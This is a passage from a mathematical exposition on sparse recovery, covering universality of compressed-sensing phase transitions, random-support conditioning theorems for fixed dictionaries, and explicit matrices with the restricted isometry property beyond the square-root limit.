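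The deviations are small when expressed as success rates. At d = n/2, random Fourier rows with signed coefficients had the largest fitted shift among the less sparse matrices. Near the halfway point, they succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than Gaussian matrices at n = 200 and about 1 point more often at n = 1,600. If the trend continued, the difference would be about 0.3 points at n = 16,384.

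Very sparse matrices deviated more at small sizes. The table gives the number of active atoms at which about half of the trials with signed coefficients succeeded.

| d and n | Gaussian | Entries −1, 0, 1 with nine tenths zero | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 200 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 and 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 and 200 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| 160 and 1,600 | 30 | 29 | 31 |

With d = 20 and 90% of the entries zero, a typical dictionary contains about 24 atoms that are entirely zero, and no method can recover a coefficient on such an atom. In the expander matrices with d = 40, Donoho and Tanner found sets of just 6 atoms that were linearly dependent. Both problems become rare as d grows. At d = 1,024, with the same fraction of zeros, the chance that a given atom is entirely zero is about 10⁻⁴⁷.

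*Compressive Sensing with Optical Chaos* reports a smaller recovery experiment with a matrix generated by optical chaos, a physical source of randomness, using n = 100 and 1,000 runs per setting. The success rates differed from those of Gaussian matrices by about 0.04 at most, and only inside the transition. Sampling error alone would produce differences of roughly that size.

### Why only the variance of the entries matters

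The dual certificate v gives a first explanation. Its inner product with an inactive atom w is the sum

w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d,

where the subscripts here denote coordinates. For Gaussian entries the sum is exactly normal. For other independent entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal with the same variance, provided that no few coordinates of v dominate. With entries ±1/√d and a v spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, the fourth moment of the sum is only 0.07 per cent below the normal value.

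The shortest certificate covers only part of the range below the transition, so a proof for the whole curve needs another method. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari, 2015) uses an iterative algorithm called *approximate message passing*. Each step multiplies the current estimate by a random matrix, applies a simple function to each coordinate, and subtracts a correction based on the previous step.

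When the simple functions are polynomials, each coordinate after a few steps is a sum of products of matrix entries. Consider the average of one such product:

- If some entry occurs in it exactly once, the average is zero, because the entries have mean zero and are independent.
- If every entry occurs exactly twice, each distinct entry contributes its variance, of order 1/n when d/n is fixed. Each also brings an index with about n possible values, so all such products together make a contribution of order one.
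- If an entry occurs three times, it contributes a factor of order n^(−3/2) but still brings only one free index. These products together become negligible as n grows.

Only the mean and variance of the matrix entries affect the limit. Bayati and colleagues represent products of the entries as labelled trees. The algorithm's correction term cancels the contributions of trees in which the algorithm passes through an entry and immediately returns through it. The coordinates then become approximately normal, and a one-variable recursion gives their variance at each step.

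From this they prove that basis pursuit has the same weak threshold for every matrix whose entries are independent, have mean zero and variance one, have tails no heavier than a normal variable's, and include a small Gaussian component. The entries need not all have the same distribution. They regard the need for a Gaussian component as an artefact of one half of the proof. Samet Oymak and Joel Tropp remove this requirement in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015). They assume independent, symmetric entries of equal variance with a bounded moment of order above four, and show that the transition occurs at the statistical dimension for basis pursuit and other convex methods.

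Donoho and Tanner's matrices with entries 0 or 1 follow the Gaussian curve even though their entries do not have mean zero. Two such atoms typically overlap by 1/2 after rescaling to unit length, so coherence guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Every atom is the vector with all coordinates 1/2 plus independent fluctuations of ±1/2. Projecting this common vector out of h removes about one dimension and leaves a dictionary with mean zero, so the large overlap it causes does almost no harm.

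### Dictionaries without randomness

Theorems about matrices with independent random entries don't cover a single fixed matrix. In *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*, Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues (2013) tested six families of deterministic matrices on random codes. Two families combine the coordinate vectors with a second basis, either sinusoids ("spikes and sines") or noiselets, which are noise-like waves. The others are Paley, Delsarte–Goethals and Grassmannian frames, and matrices built from chirps, which are waves of steadily changing frequency.

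For typical k-sparse codes, the region where convex optimisation succeeded matched the Gaussian region in every family. This held for coefficients between 0 and 1, nonnegative coefficients, real coefficients and complex coefficients, each of which has its own Gaussian curve. This is the closest classical evidence that a non-random dictionary can behave like a random one, but it is experimental and limited to these families.

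A matrix can follow the Gaussian curve and still have bad worst cases. In the earlier dictionary of 1,024 coordinate vectors and 1,024 Hadamard columns, a close relative of spikes and sines, uniqueness fails for some codes with 32 active atoms. The Gaussian curve allows about 394 active atoms at d/n = 1/2, so if this dictionary also follows the curve, basis pursuit recovers most codes with more than ten times as many active atoms as those failures. A random support of 394 atoms contains a given set of 32 with probability below 10⁻²³.

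Random subsets of structured dictionaries also resemble random matrices in their conditioning. In *Random Subsets of Structured Deterministic Frames have MANOVA Spectra*, Haikin, Zamir and Gavish (2017) selected k atoms at random from equiangular and other tight frames. The singular values of these subsets were empirically indistinguishable from those of the *MANOVA* ensemble, a classical family of random matrices that also describes random columns of a randomly oriented tight frame. Multiplying a Gaussian dictionary W by a suitable invertible d by d matrix turns it into such a frame without changing the solutions of Wz = 0. However, good conditioning of the active atoms does not by itself ensure that basis pursuit succeeds.

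### Uneven singular values and separate blocks

Whether basis pursuit recovers a code depends only on the solutions of Wz = 0, so uneven singular values need not move the threshold. If we shrink half of the 1,024 coordinates of the running example's Gaussian dictionary by a factor of 100, basis pursuit in exact arithmetic still recovers a typical code up to k ≈ 168. But if h contains errors much larger than the shrunken coordinates, only the other 512 coordinates are useful, and the statistical dimension gives a limit of about k = 70.

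Zeros do more damage when they make the dictionary block-diagonal. Suppose the 1,024 dimensions split into 16 blocks of 64, and each atom is nonzero in only one block, with 1,024 atoms per block. Each block is then a separate recovery problem, which typically succeeds with up to about 10 active atoms. A random support of 100 atoms puts about 6 in each block on average, but in more than half of all cases some block receives 11 or more, and one failed block makes the whole code wrong. A fully Gaussian dictionary recovers almost all codes at k = 100. Block-diagonal matrices matter in practice. *Phase transitions in deterministic compressed sensing, with application to magnetic resonance spectroscopy* (Monajemi, 2016) shows that certain sampling schemes have the same transitions as these matrices.

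Recovery also depends on how the active atoms are clustered. If they all fall in one block, basis pursuit typically fails beyond about 10 of them, although the dictionary has 1,024 dimensions in total.

### Correlated atoms

The standard model of correlated atoms draws each row of W from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the typical overlaps between atoms. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) locates the boundary for exact recovery in this model. The boundary doesn't depend on the sizes of the nonzero coefficients, but it does depend on their signs unless Σ is the identity.

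The same boundary applies to a noisy version of the problem, in which the *Lasso* minimises the squared error in reproducing h plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. For a given sign pattern, the Lasso's error stays bounded on one side of a sharp boundary and not on the other. *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (2025) credits the theorems establishing this to Miolane and Montanari for independent atoms and to Celentano and colleagues for correlated ones. When Σ is the identity, the boundary is the Donoho–Tanner curve.

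The geometry explains the dependence on signs. A matrix with correlated atoms can be written as GΣ^(1/2), where G is Gaussian. Basis pursuit therefore succeeds if the null space of G, which is randomly oriented, meets the descent cone only at zero after Σ^(1/2) has stretched the cone. Before stretching, the cones for different sign patterns are mirror images of each other, but stretching can make some much larger than others.

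### Pairs of nearly identical atoms

If two atoms are exactly equal, basis pursuit can move weight from one to the other without changing h or the ℓ1 norm, so no code that uses either atom is recoverable. Near-duplicates are more interesting. Keep d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, but arrange the atoms in 8,192 pairs

w = 0.9975p + 0.0707q and w′ = 0.9975p − 0.0707q,

where p and q are independent Gaussian vectors of length about one, drawn afresh for each pair. The atoms in a pair overlap by about 0.99, and different pairs are independent.

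If both atoms of two pairs are active, with coefficients 1 and −1 in each pair, the large components cancel. This leaves a vector of length about 0.2, equal to 0.1414 times the sum of two q vectors. The code has ℓ1 norm 4. By a standard large-size estimate, basis pursuit can use one atom from each of the other pairs to reproduce a typical vector of length r with an ℓ1 norm of about 17r, which is 3.4 here. This is below the true code's norm, so recovery fails with only four active atoms.

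The statistical dimension gives the general rule. In the formula for D(k), two active atoms of a Gaussian dictionary contribute 2 + 2τ² dimensions. For a pair with overlap c, the contribution is

2 + 2τ²/(1 + c) if the signs agree, and 2 + 2τ²/(1 − c) if they differ.

At c = 0.99, a pair with opposite signs uses about 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, compared with fewer than 10 for two ordinary atoms. A pair with equal signs uses fewer dimensions than two ordinary atoms. When all active atoms come in pairs with equal signs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 159 pairs, or 318 atoms, almost twice the Gaussian limit.

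Among codes with 100 randomly chosen active atoms and random signs, about 14 per cent contain both atoms of at least one pair, with opposite signs. Basis pursuit needs about 1,230 dimensions or more to recover those codes, so it typically fails on them. It would fail more often on signals that frequently combine paired atoms with opposite signs.

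## Fixed dictionaries with randomly chosen supports

The paired dictionary at the end of the last section fails on some supports of 100 atoms and works on most others. The *random-support model* suits such a dictionary, and also a trained network, because it keeps W fixed and draws the set of active atoms at random. Its theorems apply to any W for which certain measurable quantities, chiefly the coherence and the spectral norm, are small enough.

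### The Dirac comb

The standard test case combines the d coordinate vectors ("spikes") with the d vectors of the Fourier basis ("sines", which are sampled complex exponentials). For d = 1,024, this gives 2,048 atoms, and every spike overlaps every sine by exactly 1/√d = 1/32.

Tropp's *On the linear independence of spikes and sines* (2007) surveys which sets of these atoms are linearly independent. Take the 32 sines whose frequencies are multiples of 32. Their sum is 1 at every 32nd position, and they cancel everywhere else. The sum of 32 evenly spaced spikes is the same vector, called the *Dirac comb*. The comb therefore has two codes with 32 active atoms each, so these 64 atoms are linearly dependent. The Hadamard dictionary of the first section has the same weakness.

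No smaller set of spikes and sines is dependent. Let F be the matrix of overlaps between a chosen spikes and b chosen sines. The extreme eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of these atoms are 1 − ‖F‖ and 1 + ‖F‖, where ‖F‖ is the largest singular value of F, so the atoms are independent exactly when ‖F‖ < 1. The squared norm ‖F‖² is at most the sum of the squared entries, ab/d, which is less than 1 whenever a + b < 2√d = 64. Any set of fewer than 64 atoms is therefore independent, a bound due to Donoho and Stark. The spark is thus 64, and every k-sparse code is unique for k up to 31, whereas coherence alone guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 16.

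The comb exists because 1,024 is not prime. Tao proved that when d is prime, any d spikes and sines are independent. At d = 1,021, a prime, the dictionary therefore has full spark, and every code with up to 510 active atoms is unique. As Tropp notes, Tao's algebraic proof gives no information about conditioning, and near-dependence can occur in any dimension. A smooth pulse can be concentrated in a short time interval and a narrow frequency band at once, so the spans of 64 adjacent spikes and 64 adjacent sines nearly share a vector. With d = 1,024, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of these 128 atoms is below 0.0001.

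Other structured sets are harmless, such as adjacent spikes combined with spread-out sines. In this case, the large sieve, an inequality from number theory, bounds ‖F‖². For 256 adjacent spikes and 256 sines spaced four apart, it gives ‖F‖² < 0.5. Whether structure in the supports helps or hurts therefore depends on how it matches the overlaps.

### Random spikes and sines

Shifting the comb in time and frequency produces 1,024 dependent sets of 64 atoms. A random support of 256 atoms contains one of them with probability about 10⁻⁵⁸. Larger dependent sets and nearly dependent ones also exist, so a theorem about typical supports has to control ‖F‖ directly.

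Candès and Romberg allowed an adversary to choose the spikes, while the sines are random. If the total number of atoms is at most

0.2791 d/√((s + 1) ln d),

then ‖F‖² stays below 1/2 except with a probability of order d^(−s), up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1,024 and s = 1, this allows 76 atoms in total, only slightly more than the 63 that are always independent. Tropp points out that the logarithm is unavoidable when one set is arbitrary, because an adversary can choose spikes that form part of a comb.

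When the spikes and sines are both chosen at random, the logarithm disappears. Tropp proves that, for any ε > 0 and large enough d, their total number can be a constant fraction of d, and ‖F‖² reaches 1/2 with probability at most exp(−d^(1/2 − ε)). The constant depends on ε, and the theorem gives no value for it. The probability bound is nearly optimal. There are about exp(√d ln d) ways to choose 2√d spikes and sines, so if the failure probability were as small as exp(−d^(1/2 + ε)), the expected number of dependent sets of this size would be below one. Then none could exist, but the comb is a dependent set of this size.

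If a random block of the Fourier matrix behaves like a block of a random unitary matrix, then ‖F‖ is about 0.66 for a typical support of 128 spikes and 128 sines at d = 1,024. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix then lie between about 0.34 and 1.66, so these 256 atoms are far from linearly dependent, although some sets of 64 atoms are dependent.

### Tropp's theorem for general dictionaries

A theorem that Tropp published in 2008 extends this to any dictionary with unit-length atoms. It uses the *spectral norm* ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ average n/d, so ‖W‖² is at least n/d, with equality for tight frames. As Barg and colleagues restate the theorem, suppose that s ≥ 1 and

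√(s μ² k log(k + 1)) + (k/n)‖W‖² ≤ cδ,

where c is a universal constant. Then all but a fraction k^(−s) of the supports with k atoms satisfy the restricted isometry inequality with constant δ, for every code on those supports.

The first term requires k to be at most of order 1/(μ² log k). If the coherence is near 1/√d, this limit is of order d/log k, almost the square of the √d limit that coherence gives for all supports. For a tight frame, the second term is k/d. If a dictionary has both properties, random sets of order d/log n atoms are therefore well conditioned.

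The spectral norm matters because coherence does not depend on the signs of the overlaps. Suppose every atom of the running example (d = 1,024, n = 16,384) has inner product 0.177 with one fixed direction. This raises the average overlap from 0 to 1/32, which is no larger than a typical overlap in a Gaussian dictionary. But the overlaps add up instead of cancelling, so on almost any support, a code with 100 equal coefficients maps to a vector whose squared length is about four times that of the code. The problem shows up in the spectral norm, since ‖W‖² is at least 512, compared with 16 for a tight frame.

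The matrix H of overlaps is WᵀW with its diagonal set to zero. The proof bounds the norm of the block of H indexed by a random support.

1. *Separate rows from columns.* The same random support selects both the rows and the columns of the block. A device called decoupling splits the n atoms into two halves and keeps only overlaps between active atoms in different halves. This costs a constant factor and makes the choice of rows independent of the choice of columns.
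2. *Sample the columns.* A lemma of Rudelson and Vershynin covers k columns drawn at random from the n columns of a matrix A. Their norm is typically at most √(k/n)‖A‖ plus a multiple of √(log k) times the length of the longest column.
3. *Sample the rows.* Applying the lemma again reduces the full matrix to the block. Each column of the block contains at most k overlaps of size at most μ, so its length is at most μ√k. This produces the term with μ²k log k, and the two factors √(k/n) produce (k/n)‖W‖².
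4. *Turn averages into probabilities.* The same steps bound high powers of the norm. Markov's inequality then shows that a large norm is rare.

### Unique codes and recovery on a typical support

A well-conditioned support has linearly independent atoms, but this does not guarantee a unique code. If an atom outside the support S lies in the span of S, it can replace one of the active atoms without changing h. This cannot happen in a full-spark dictionary when k < d, but we need to check for it in other dictionaries.

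Let w be an outside atom, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of W_SᵀW_S. The squared length of the projection of w onto the span of S is at most

‖W_Sᵀw‖²/λ ≤ kμ²/λ.

If the projection of every outside atom onto the span of S has squared length below 1, no outside atom lies in the span. Any other support of at most k atoms then meets the span of S in fewer than k dimensions, and the argument used for full spark applies. When the coefficients have a continuous distribution, the code is with probability one the only one for its signal with k or fewer active atoms. In the example with 128 spikes and 128 sines, λ is about 0.34 and ‖W_Sᵀw‖² is 128/1,024 = 0.125. The projection therefore has squared length at most 0.125/0.34 ≈ 0.37, so almost every code on this support is unique.

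Basis pursuit needs a dual certificate. The shortest one has inner product with an outside atom w equal to a sum of k signs weighted by the entries of the vector

q = (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀw.

If the signs of the coefficients are independent fair coin flips, then by Hoeffding's inequality this sum reaches 1 in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−1/(2‖q‖²)). Since ‖q‖² is at most kμ²/λ², it is enough for kμ² to be at most a small constant divided by ln n, which again allows k of order d/ln n.

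The sixteen mutually unbiased bases of the running example have μ = 1/32. By the random-matrix law that Haikin and colleagues observed for subsets of tight frames, a typical support of 20 atoms has λ ≈ 0.75. The failure probabilities for the 16,364 atoms outside the support add up to about 0.02, so basis pursuit recovers at least 98 per cent of the sign patterns on such a support. These probabilities are over random signs, rather than over random atoms as they were when W was Gaussian.

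For noisy signals, Candès and Plan proved a comparable result for the Lasso in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (2008). In the version that Barg and colleagues give, the noise has variance σ² per coordinate and k is at most a constant times n/(‖W‖² ln n), which equals d/ln n for a tight frame. The squared error in reproducing Wx is then at most a constant times kσ² ln n. If the support were known in advance, the average squared error would be kσ², which is smaller by a logarithmic factor. The theorem bounds the error in the reconstructed signal, not in the code.

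### Statistical restricted isometry

Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour introduced the *statistical restricted isometry property*, which weakens the restricted isometry property by requiring the inequality to hold for only a fraction 1 − ε of the k-sparse codes. Barg and colleagues use the same name for Tropp's stronger condition, which requires the inequality to hold for every code on a fraction 1 − ε of the *supports*. They note that the weaker version is not sufficient for sparse recovery.

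The Dirac comb shows how much the two conditions differ. The Gram matrix of its 64 atoms has one eigenvalue of 0, one of 2, and 62 of 1. A random code of length one on these atoms has only a small component along the eigenvectors for 0 and 2, so the squared length of the vector it produces is typically between 0.97 and 1.03. Most codes on this support therefore pass the test for codes, even though the atoms are dependent and the support fails Tropp's condition.

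Even Tropp's condition does not guarantee uniqueness. A dictionary of 8,192 Gaussian atoms in 1,024 dimensions, each included twice, is a counterexample. About 97 per cent of its 30-atom supports contain no duplicates, so they behave like 30 Gaussian atoms, and their Gram matrices have eigenvalues between roughly 0.69 and 1.37. Yet no code on any support is unique, because every active atom can be replaced by its copy. Near-isometry does not rule this out because it constrains only the active atoms, and the copies are outside the support.

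Barg and colleagues therefore add a condition on outside atoms, which they call *statistical incoherence*. For most supports S, every outside atom w must satisfy ‖W_Sᵀw‖² ≤ α. In the duplicated dictionary, the copy of an active atom gives a value of at least 1. They prove that both conditions together, with

α = (1 − δ)²/(8 ln(2n/ε)),

make basis pursuit exact for a random support and random signs with probability at least 1 − 3ε. The 8 in place of Hoeffding's 2 keeps the certificate's inner products with outside atoms below 1/2, which makes recovery stable. If a code is only approximately sparse, the total absolute error outside its k largest coefficients is at most four times the total absolute value of the coefficients there.

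Statistical incoherence also explains why a few large overlaps need not matter. The quantity ‖W_Sᵀw‖² is a sum of k squared overlaps, and for a random support it stays close to k times the average squared overlap. If the active atoms are revealed one at a time, each changes the expected sum by at most about 2μ², so the sum typically deviates from its mean by no more than the order of μ²√k. Barg and colleagues use this to show that a coherence of order k^(−1/4) is enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the average squared overlap is of order 1/k. Tropp's theorem requires a coherence of order k^(−1/2). For a Gaussian dictionary of the running example's size and k = 30, the sum averages 30/1,024 ≈ 0.03 and its largest value among all outside atoms is about 0.07, while the coherence bound kμ² gives 0.97.

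### When some atoms are used more often

These theorems assume that every set of k atoms is equally likely, which is rarely true. In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) decomposed patches of a photograph into wavelets and counted how often each wavelet had a large coefficient. Large wavelets, which capture low frequencies, appeared much more often than small ones.

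Their model gives each atom i its own probability pᵢ, with the probabilities adding up to k. It flips an independent coin for each atom and keeps only outcomes with exactly k active atoms. The theorem replaces k/d by a weighted quantity,

M = the maximum over atoms i of the sum of pⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all other atoms j.

This is the sum of squared overlaps that the worst atom is expected to have with the active ones. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix with entries √pᵢ, and let H again be the matrix of overlaps. For every r ≥ 2e²‖ΛHΛ‖, the probability that an eigenvalue of W_SᵀW_S differs from 1 by r or more is at most

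216 n exp(−min{ r²/(4e²M), r/(2μ) }).

An overlap between two frequently used atoms therefore raises M more than the same overlap between rare ones. Suppose that in the running example 40 atoms are each active half the time, so they make up 20 of the 50 active atoms on average, and the other 16,344 atoms share the remaining 30 equally. If all overlaps are about 1/32, M is about 0.05. If the 40 frequent atoms overlap one another by 0.1, M rises to about 0.22. If 40 of the rare atoms do so instead, M stays at about 0.05.

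Ruetz and Schnass also prove that basis pursuit recovers a code with random signs with probability at least 1 − ε if ‖ΛHΛ‖ ≤ 1/(4e²) and

μ ≤ 1/(4L) and M ≤ 1/(16e²L), where L = ln(220n/ε).

The coherence may therefore be as large as a constant divided by ln n, for any k. For equal probabilities and a tight frame, M is at most k/d, and the theorem again allows k of order d/ln n. The constants are too large for the recovery theorem to apply to the running example. It requires a coherence below 0.017, but every dictionary of this shape has a coherence of at least 0.030 by the Welch bound. For the sixteen unbiased bases, the eigenvalue bound is informative only up to k = 2.

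In one of their experiments, the weighted quantities predicted recovery better than coherence did. They recorded 512 coefficients of 64 by 64 image patches, choosing the frequencies either uniformly or with more weight on some. The table gives the coherence, the weighted overlap √M and the mean squared error of basis pursuit.

| Choice of frequencies | Coherence | √M | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.89 | 3.80 | 0.18 |
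| Variable density | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The variable-density design has the higher coherence but a third of the error. The patches were not exactly sparse, so the experiment does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Knowing the probabilities also improves the decoder. Ruetz and Schnass multiply W on the left by the inverse square root of WΛ²Wᵀ, rescale the resulting atoms to unit length and then run basis pursuit. The improvement comes from the rescaling, which penalizes coefficients on frequently used atoms less. In tests with 256 atoms in 128 dimensions and 1,000 signals for each support size, the method raised recovery rates for supports drawn with unequal probabilities.

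The guarantees for basis pursuit still assume random signs, which rules out nonnegative coefficients. For orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, the theorem of Ruetz and Schnass assumes a random support but not random signs. The sparsity it allows depends on the sizes of the coefficients. If they shrink geometrically, k can still be of order d/log n. If they are all equal, M can be at most 1/(16e²k), and because M is about k/d, k is again limited to order √d.

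The model allows atoms to have unequal frequencies but selects them independently, apart from fixing the number of active atoms, so it does not cover features that tend to occur together.

### Incoherent subsets of a coherent dictionary

Some useful dictionaries, such as large wavelet and Gabor frames (collections of short waves at many positions and frequencies), have coherence close to 1. Adding atoms to these frames lets them represent more signals sparsely, but it also makes neighbouring atoms almost identical. A random support then probably contains two such neighbours, so no theorem about most supports can hold. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) changes the model so that a support never contains two atoms that overlap too much.

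The model activates each atom independently with probability k/n and rejects the result if any two active atoms overlap by more than a cut-off μ₀. For every r ≥ 6‖W‖²k/n, an eigenvalue of W_SᵀW_S then differs from 1 by more than r with probability at most

54 n exp(−min{ r/(6μ₀), nr²/(36k‖W‖²) }).

The coherence of the whole dictionary does not appear in the bound. For a tight frame and a cut-off of order 1/log n, supports with on the order of d/log n atoms are well conditioned. A more general version allows different probabilities for different atoms.

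The rejection step makes the choices dependent, so the usual inequalities for sums of independent matrices do not apply. Schnass instead reveals the atoms one at a time. Given the earlier choices, the chance that the next atom is active is at most k/n, since rejection only removes supports with conflicts. The deviations from these conditional probabilities form a martingale, and a matrix version of Freedman's inequality bounds their sum. For a tight frame in the running example, the constants again make the bound useful only for k ≤ 2.

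The paired dictionary of the last section shows the effect at a realistic size. With a cut-off of 0.2, the model rejects almost only supports that contain both atoms of a pair, which overlap by 0.99. At k = 100, about 74 per cent of random supports pass. Each support that passes has at most one atom from any pair, so it behaves like 100 independent Gaussian atoms, with a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.47. The smallest eigenvalue of a rejected support is 0.01 or less.

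The theorem covers only the conditioning of the active atoms. In the paired dictionary, every active atom has a near-copy outside the support, so statistical incoherence fails for every support. The shortest dual certificate usually fails too, because its inner product with the near-copy exceeds 1 for about 40 of the 100 active atoms. A different certificate can still exist. The statistical dimension for these codes is about 650, well below 1,024, so basis pursuit should typically recover them.

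## Explicit matrices that pass the square-root limit

The restricted isometry property requires a matrix to behave well on every support, whereas theorems about random supports allow a few bad ones. Almost every Gaussian matrix has the property for k up to the order of d/log(n/k), but nobody has proved that an explicit matrix does. Terence Tao posed finding one as an open problem in 2007. A construction is *explicit* if a computer can generate the entries without random choices, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

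It is easy to construct an explicit matrix whose sparse codes are unique, but hard to prove that different codes give well-separated vectors. Chebotarëv proved that every square block of a Fourier matrix of prime order is invertible. This applies to the Fourier matrix of order 16,369, a prime close to the running example's n = 16,384. Any 1,024 of its rows therefore form a dictionary with spark 1,025, so every code with up to 512 active atoms is unique. But if the rows are adjacent, neighbouring atoms overlap by 0.99, and even two codes with one active atom each can give almost the same vector.

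### Gershgorin's circle theorem

The usual proof starts from coherence. Let S be a set of k atoms, λ an eigenvalue of W_SᵀW_S and x its eigenvector, and let xᵢ be the entry of x with the largest absolute value. Row i of the eigenvalue equation equates (λ − 1)xᵢ with the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over the other atoms in S. No |xⱼ| exceeds |xᵢ|, so

|λ − 1| ≤ the sum of |wᵢ·wⱼ| over j ≠ i ≤ (k − 1)μ.

This is Gershgorin's circle theorem for unit-length atoms, and it proves the earlier bound δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

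Matrices with low coherence are not hard to write down. Gamarnik (2018), in *Explicit construction of RIP matrices is Ramsey-hard*, describes one by DeVore. Each column represents a polynomial P of degree at most r over a finite field with z elements, and each row represents a pair (x, y). The entry is 1/√z if y = P(x) and 0 otherwise. Two different polynomials agree in at most r places, so the inner product of their columns is at most r/z. With z = 32 and r = 2, the matrix has 1,024 rows and 32,768 columns, of which we can keep 16,384. The coherence is at most 1/16, so the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 8.

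The sixteen mutually unbiased bases do better, with μ = 1/32. Gershgorin's bound then gives δ_2k < 1/√2, the condition for basis pursuit, for k up to 11. By the Welch bound, no choice of atoms can have much lower coherence, so this argument only works for k up to order √d.

Gershgorin's bound adds up overlaps as if they all had the same sign. For 100 atoms with pairwise overlaps of ±1/32, it allows eigenvalues up to 99/32 ≈ 3.1 away from 1. One eigenvalue is that far away if all the signs are positive, but if the signs are random, the largest deviation is only about 0.6. When all overlaps have the same size, as in an equiangular tight frame, no bound that ignores their signs can improve on (k − 1)μ.

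### Flat restricted isometry

Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2011), in *Explicit Constructions of RIP Matrices and Related Problems*, were the first to prove that an explicit matrix passes the √d limit. Their matrices are complex, so they used phases, the complex counterpart of signs.

Their first step reduces the problem to finitely many sums. A dictionary has the *flat restricted isometry property* of order k with constant θ if, for any two disjoint sets I and J of at most k atoms each,

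|⟨the sum of the atoms in I, the sum of the atoms in J⟩| ≤ θ√(|I||J|).

This involves only codes whose nonzero coefficients all equal 1. An arbitrary code splits into layers of coefficients with similar sizes, and combining the layers multiplies the bound by a logarithmic factor. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Mixon, 2014), which explains and refines the proof, gives the bound δ_k ≤ 150 θ log k. If every overlap has size 1/√d and nothing cancels, θ is k/√d, which gives the square-root limit again.

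Proving a different amount of cancellation for every size of I and J is awkward, so Bourgain and colleagues prove a single weaker bound, θ′k, for all sizes. If the coherence is at most 1/k, the absolute value of the sum is also at most |I||J|/k. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so it is at most √(θ′|I||J|), which is the flat property with θ = √θ′.

The condition μ ≤ 1/k again restricts k to the order of √d. The escape is an inequality that exchanges a small constant for a higher order:

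δ_sk ≤ 2s·δ_k for every whole number s ≥ 1.

If δ_k is a small negative power of d at k = √d, then δ_sk stays small for s up to almost the inverse of that power. Mixon calculates that this method could reach an order of about d^(3/4) at best.

### Chirps and additive structure

The atoms of Bourgain and colleagues are *chirps*, waves whose frequency rises steadily. Let p be a prime and write e(t) for exp(2πit/p). The chirp with parameters a and b has the coordinates

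e(ax² + bx)/√p, for x = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

Two chirps with the same a and different b are orthogonal. If a₁ ≠ a₂, completing the square turns their inner product into a classical Gauss sum. Its absolute value is exactly 1/√p, and apart from a factor that depends only on p and a₁ − a₂, its phase is

e(−(b₁ − b₂)²/(4(a₁ − a₂))),

with division modulo p. So for each pair (a₁, a₂) the question is how well terms of this form cancel as b₁ and b₂ range over two sets.

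The answer depends on the sets' *additive energy*, the number of ways to choose four members with b₁ + b₂ = b₃ + b₄. The numbers 1 to 10 have energy 670. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have energy 190, the minimum for ten numbers, because two of their sums agree only when they use the same two numbers. Repeated use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that for a set B with energy E, the sum over b₁ and b₂ in B is at most

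|B|·E^(1/4)·p^(1/8).

The energy is at most |B|³. When |B| = √p and the energy reaches this maximum, the bound is |B|², the same as with no cancellation. If the energy is p^(−γ) times its maximum, the bound shrinks by a factor of p^(−γ/4).

The bound must hold for every choice of I and J, so every large subset of the allowed values of b must have low energy. Bourgain and colleagues allow only numbers whose digits in base 2M are all below M. In base 10, these would be the numbers with digits 0 to 4. Adding two such numbers never produces a carry, so they add like points of a grid in many dimensions, and large subsets of such a grid have many distinct sums. A theorem from additive combinatorics then implies that these subsets have low energy.

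Low energy is enough if I and J involve few values of a. If they involve many, the proof needs cancellation between the multipliers 1/(a₁ − a₂). The construction therefore uses the values a = x² + Ux for x = 1, …, L, with a large constant U. With these values, two sums of m reciprocals 1/(a − aⱼ) are equal only if they contain the same terms.

### The size of the gain

For all large d and every n between d and d^(1+ε), the theorem gives an explicit matrix with restricted isometry of order d^(1/2+ε) and constant d^(−ε). Bourgain and colleagues gave no value for ε. The table lists the exponents that others later worked out or improved. It includes one from *Explicit RIP matrices* (Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan, 2021) and one that *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) credits to a second 2011 paper by Bourgain and the same four colleagues.

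| Construction or analysis | Order of restricted isometry, as a power of d |
|---|---|
| Low coherence | 1/2 |
| Bourgain and colleagues, first paper | 1/2 + 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Mixon | 1/2 + 4.4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Bourgain and colleagues, second paper | 1/2 + 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Ford and colleagues | 1/2 + 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kümmerle and Mixon | 2/3 |

Mixon kept the atoms of the first paper, generalised its proof and used a linear program to optimise the free parameters, which made the gain about 8,000 times larger. He attributes the remaining loss to constants in additive combinatorics, and Ford and colleagues used later progress in that field.

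None of the gains below 2/3 matters at any practical size. With the exponent of Ford and colleagues, d^(1/2+ε) reaches twice √d only when d has about 3.7 million digits. Their range of n also doesn't include sixteen atoms per dimension until d is about that large.

### Two thirds without using signs

Until 2026, many researchers attributed the square-root limit to ignoring the signs of the overlaps. Kümmerle and Mixon quote a 2010 survey in which Holger Rauhut writes that Gershgorin's bound seems to be the best possible using only the overlaps' absolute values. This is true when all overlaps are equally large, but Kümmerle and Mixon show that it is false in general.

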